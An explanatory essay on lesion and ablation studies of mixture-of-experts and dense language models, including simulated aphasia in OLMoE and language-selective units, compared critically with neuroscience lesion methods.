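In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For 1,565 transistors this had no effect, for another 1,560 it stopped all three games, and for the remaining 385 it stopped one or two. Some of these 385 were necessary only for Donkey Kong, so they would pass both the necessity and specificity tests as "Donkey Kong transistors".

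Each transistor in the processor is part of a small circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and none is devoted to a particular game. Damaging a transistor therefore stops any game that needs its circuit while starting. For this reason, Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would carry over to other games. They suggest that the damage would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation, such as the same calculation.

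Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. Some switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five the researchers examined had no direct role in setting it. Similarly, a router may often send chemistry text to an expert even though what that expert computes has little to do with chemistry.

The processor has specialised parts, including an arithmetic unit and registers that store numbers. The experiment did not identify them because it tested whole games, and each game depends on many of these parts. Testing a language model with chemistry or programming exams may have the same problem.

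The comparison is limited because engineers designed the processor with little spare capacity. Disabling a single transistor stopped every game in 44 per cent of cases, whereas removing a single expert usually makes little difference. The experiment therefore shows how lesion studies can mislead, but not how often they do so in trained networks.

### Imitating aphasia by scrambling experts

Some researchers deliberately damage language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. They hope to test treatments on the damaged models. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged OLMoE, which has 1,024 experts in all, to imitate Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

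The researchers damaged an expert by replacing its parameters with random numbers rather than setting its output to zero, because damaged brain tissue often remains active. They damaged one expert at a time and tested the model on meaning and grammar. The meaning test measured how well the model's ratings of the similarity of two sentences correlated with people's ratings. In the grammar test, the model had to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

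For each test, they then ranked the experts whose damage had lowered the score and scrambled a growing share of them at once. Four experts ranked in the top 15 for both tests, so the researchers left these "core" experts intact in this step. Finally, they froze the damaged experts and retrained the undamaged ones.

| Condition | Meaning (correlation) | Grammar (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.569 | 75.4% |
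| Most important single expert scrambled | 0.447 | 71.8% |
| Number of experts whose damage lowered the score | 551 | 1,020 |
| Top 10% of those experts scrambled | 0.107 | 57.4% |
| Damaged model chosen for retraining | 0.089 | 57.4% |
| After retraining on everyday dialogue | 0.210 | 65.4% |
| After retraining on material from the same test | 0.619 | 98.9% |

The counts of 551 and 1,020 don't identify two specialised groups. If scrambling an expert raised or lowered the score at random, about 512 of the 1,024 experts would lower it, and 551 is only slightly more. The grammar count includes nearly every expert in the model, so at least 547 experts are on both lists. Most of these have tiny effects. On the meaning test, scrambling even the fifteenth most important expert lowered the correlation by only 0.005.

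The group results seem stronger, since scrambling about 55 experts almost eliminated the correlation on the meaning test, but Wang, Sun and colleagues report no comparison with scrambling an equal number of random experts. Scrambled experts still add meaningless output to the residual stream, and this noise may have caused some of the damage. The paper also doesn't report how scrambling the meaning experts affected grammar, or how scrambling the grammar experts affected meaning, so the experiment can't establish even a single dissociation.

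According to the paper, Broca-like problems come from widespread damage and Wernicke-like problems from more localised damage. Part of this difference comes from the counting method, because the grammar list is nearly twice as long, so a tenth of it is about 102 experts.

The evidence that the damaged models resemble patients consists of a few samples of text. The researchers had 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia and 63 from people with Wernicke's, and they planned to compare features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, but the results they present are answers to one question about how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The model with damaged meaning experts began, "Alright, let me understand the process of a process", and the one with damaged grammar experts repeated the word "classic" five times. A patient with Broca's aphasia also repeated words, but so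 do language models with many kinds of damage, including the loss of their super experts.

Retraining on dialogue restored 44 per cent of the lost grammar score, but only 25 per cent of the lost meaning score. The much higher scores in the last row exceed those of the intact model, so they are a poor measure of recovery. The damaged model had evidently learned to do the tests, and an undamaged model might have improved just as much with the same practice. Still, the gains from dialogue alone show that the surviving parts could regain some performance while the experts remained scrambled.

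### Whether the routing makes damage look local

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), added the missing control by comparing OLMoE with OLMo, a related model without experts. The researchers damaged whole experts in OLMoE and groups of feed-forward neurons in OLMo.

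To find the parts to damage, they trained one copy of each model on speech from patients with Broca's aphasia and another on speech from patients with Wernicke's. They gave each expert or group of neurons the score

score = Σ |*g* × θ|

where θ is one of its parameters and *g* is that parameter's gradient at one training step. The sum covers all of the component's parameters and all the training steps. They then went back to the original models and scrambled the components with the highest scores, up to 2 per cent of the total, or about 20 experts in OLMoE.

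They tested the damaged models with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test of conversation, comprehension, repetition and naming. It is scored out of 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. Scores fell as the damage increased, and damaging the chosen components lowered them more than damaging the same number of random ones. This is better evidence that the choice of experts matters than the first study offered.

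But the intact models scored only between 93.97 and 94.82, so losing about one point was enough to count as aphasia. The overall score also can't distinguish the two kinds of aphasia. In OLMoE, scrambling the Wernicke experts lowered the score faster than scrambling the Broca experts, while in OLMo the two kinds of damage soon had similar effects. The researchers infer from this that OLMoE separates the two functions more clearly, but it could equally mean that one group contained experts of greater general importance. Separate scores for comprehension and fluency would be a better test.

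For the copies trained on patients' speech, a classifier correctly identified the kind of patient being imitated in 85 per cent of OLMoE's Broca outputs and 90 per cent of its Wernicke outputs, compared with 80 and 95 per cent for OLMo. These results don't cover the damaged models, for which the evidence of distinct symptoms is again a sample conversation. In it, OLMoE with Broca damage replied with little more than "Yes" when asked how it was today.

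Wang, Zheng and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that routing makes damage to experts look more local than the underlying functions are. Their score could contribute to this effect because an expert's parameters have a gradient only when the expert runs. An expert that often receives tokens from patients' speech can build up a high score, while one that never receives any stays at zero. In OLMo, every neuron processes every token, which spreads the scores more evenly. The scores would therefore be somewhat concentrated in a few experts even if both models distributed language functions in the same way.

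The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matched the number of experts but not how often the router used them. A fairer control would scramble low-scoring experts that ran equally often on the test questions. Comparing the two models can't settle the question either, because an expert and a group of neurons are very different units. It does show that a model without experts can produce similar symptoms, so these symptoms are weak evidence that OLMoE has an expert for grammar or meaning.

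### Language units in models without experts

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from neuroscience for finding the brain's language regions. Neuroscientists compare a person's brain activity when reading sentences with their activity when reading strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 such strings, then selected the units that were most active for the sentences relative to the strings.

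In ten models, zeroing the top 0.125 per cent of these units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while zeroing random units had little effect. With the top 1 per cent zeroed, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", and Mistral-7B wrote "fool" repeatedly.

The researchers recorded the output of each whole layer, so each of these units is one number in the residual stream at a given depth, not a neuron inside a feed-forward network. Every later layer takes those numbers as input, whatever the text is about. Zeroing them could therefore damage processing in general, even though they respond more strongly to sentences than to equations or computer code.

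The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. Removing the units chosen for demanding reasoning had the expected effect on difficult mathematics problems in only three of ten models, and removing those chosen for understanding other people's beliefs had the expected effect in four. A person with damage confined to the language regions can often still do arithmetic and reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the models did not show this separation. Without their language units, the models could no longer process a question in words, so they failed every task. An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the researchers work, nonetheless includes a quotation comparing this damage to a stroke that impairs language and leaves everything else intact.

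Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer separation. They studied six models without experts, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four areas. For each task they used pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "the key", which calls for "is", and "the keys", which calls for "are". Each feed-forward neuron got the score

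score = (activity on first prompt − activity on second prompt) × effect of its activity on the answer

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "the key" and 1 for "the keys", and each extra unit of activity raises the lead of "is" over "are" by 0.4. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron that is equally active for both prompts scores zero, even if the model can't process either prompt without it.

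The researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different areas. For each task, the researchers then replaced the activity of its neurons with the same neurons' activity on the other prompt in the pair, and tested the model on the remaining tasks.

| Area of the task used to choose neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that area | Accuracy lost in other areas |
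|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that these neurons are specific to an area, and it avoids a weakness of the neuron experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who tested each damaged model only on the subject they had removed. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-2, an older model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and reasoning but not between the kinds of reasoning.

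The two studies seem to disagree about language because they define it differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond to sentences but not to nonsense, which include much of what a model needs to read a question. Han and colleagues selected neurons that change a particular answer, such as "is" or "are", so their method excludes much of what language shares with other tasks. Removing their language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left reasoning largely intact. The neurons were also far from strictly necessary, especially for social reasoning.

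None of these models had a router, yet tasks of the same kind still shared neurons. Specialised parts can therefore form without experts, and they need not line up with experts in a model that has them. Han and colleagues suggest that such specialisation may be a general property of intelligent systems. They sorted the tasks by what neuroscientists know about brain networks, but point out that many of these tasks have not been tested directly in people.

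### Experts modelled on brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) deliberately built the brain's divisions into language models. They took small pretrained models, including Llama-3.2-1B, and made four copies of every layer, including its attention. The copies became experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and a router picks one for each token in each layer.

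Training had three stages. The first updated only the experts, using 3,055 worked answers in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of the four experts. The second updated only the routers, using the same answers. The third updated the whole model, using 939,000 general examples without such labels. The experts remained largely specialised after this last stage. The routers sent most tokens of mathematics problems to the logic experts and most tokens of an empathy test to the social experts, though the first few layers relied mainly on the language experts.

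As a control, the researchers trained another version that assigned sentences to experts at random in the first stage. When built on Llama, the version with brain-like experts averaged 36.3 on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 33.6 for the random version and 35.8 for a version without experts. With OLMo-2-1B, the averages were 38.7, 37.6 and 37.7 respectively. Meaningful labels therefore gave better results than random ones, but only slightly better results than having no experts.

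Removal worked much better than in ordinary models. According to the 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, removing the logic experts greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social experts raised them slightly. In broader exams, some groups of questions depended on one kind of expert and others on several. The logic experts therefore come fairly close to passing the necessity and specificity tests for mathematics. But all four experts in a layer started as copies of the original trained layer, so the other three might recover the lost ability with little retraining.

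These models can also be used to check the brain-mapping method, because the researchers know what they trained each expert to do. The comparison between sentences and made-up words correctly picked out the language experts, and a test of demanding reasoning picked out mainly the logic experts. The standard test for understanding other people's minds failed to find the social experts, which AlKhamissi and colleagues think is probably because it has only ten stories of each kind. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a component.

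Experts in this design differ from those in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model in two major ways. Each has its own attention, and the logic experts in all the layers learned from the same labels, so together they form one unit.

### Where the comparison with brains holds

Brains and mixture-of-experts models both show partial specialisation. Damage to the visual region MT makes problems perceiving motion more likely but doesn't guarantee them. DeepSeek-R1 could still solve most competition problems without the experts it used only for mathematics. Redundancy may explain some of the remaining ability in both cases, since the MT on the other side of the brain, or a substitute expert, may do much of what the damaged or removed part did.

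Damage to a shared part can have wide effects in a brain or an artificial network. A stroke that destroys white matter can disconnect intact regions. Similarly, removing a few super experts disrupts attention in later, unaltered layers.

Damaged brains and damaged models can both regain abilities with training, but a brain also begins to change after an injury without treatment. A model's parameters stay fixed until someone trains it. Without retraining, it will perform the same a month after the damage as on the first day, and it can compensate only through responses it already has, as when routers in later layers pick different experts.

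### Where the comparison fails

A brain region stays in place and its connections usually change slowly, whereas a router chooses experts for each token in each layer. An expert may process "catalyst" but not the next word. This makes the damage from removing an expert easier to limit, because the removal directly affects only the tokens that would have used it. But it also makes the expert's function harder to remove completely, because the router can immediately send those tokens to other experts.

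A stroke in one region of the brain often cuts fibres that serve other regions. Deleting an expert can't do this, because experts have no direct connections to each other and the shared residual stream still carries information to later layers. However, attention, the embeddings and any shared experts process text on every subject, so they may hold part of the ability that an engineer wants to remove, and deleting them would ruin the model.

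Experts also have no standard layout across models. Human brains have broadly the same layout, so Broca could look for damage in the same part of Lelong's brain as in Leborgne's. But two models with the same mixture-of-experts design can divide the work differently if they start from different random parameters. Han and colleagues found that similar groups of tasks shared neurons in all six of their models, but an engineer could not use this finding to locate those neurons in a seventh. Engineers must therefore map each model separately, which makes removal harder to prepare.

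The main advantage of artificial networks is that researchers can remove a part exactly and then put it back. They can test the same model before and after, whereas neurologists seldom know how well a patient did before a stroke. Researchers can also repeat each test as often as they like, and remove experts in pairs or larger groups to find those that compensate for each other's loss. This makes it much easier to find a removal that affects only one ability, if one exists. But changing a single expert can still affect several abilities. When Wang, Sun and colleagues scrambled only expert 57 in the first layer of OLMoE, the model became worse at both meaning and grammar.
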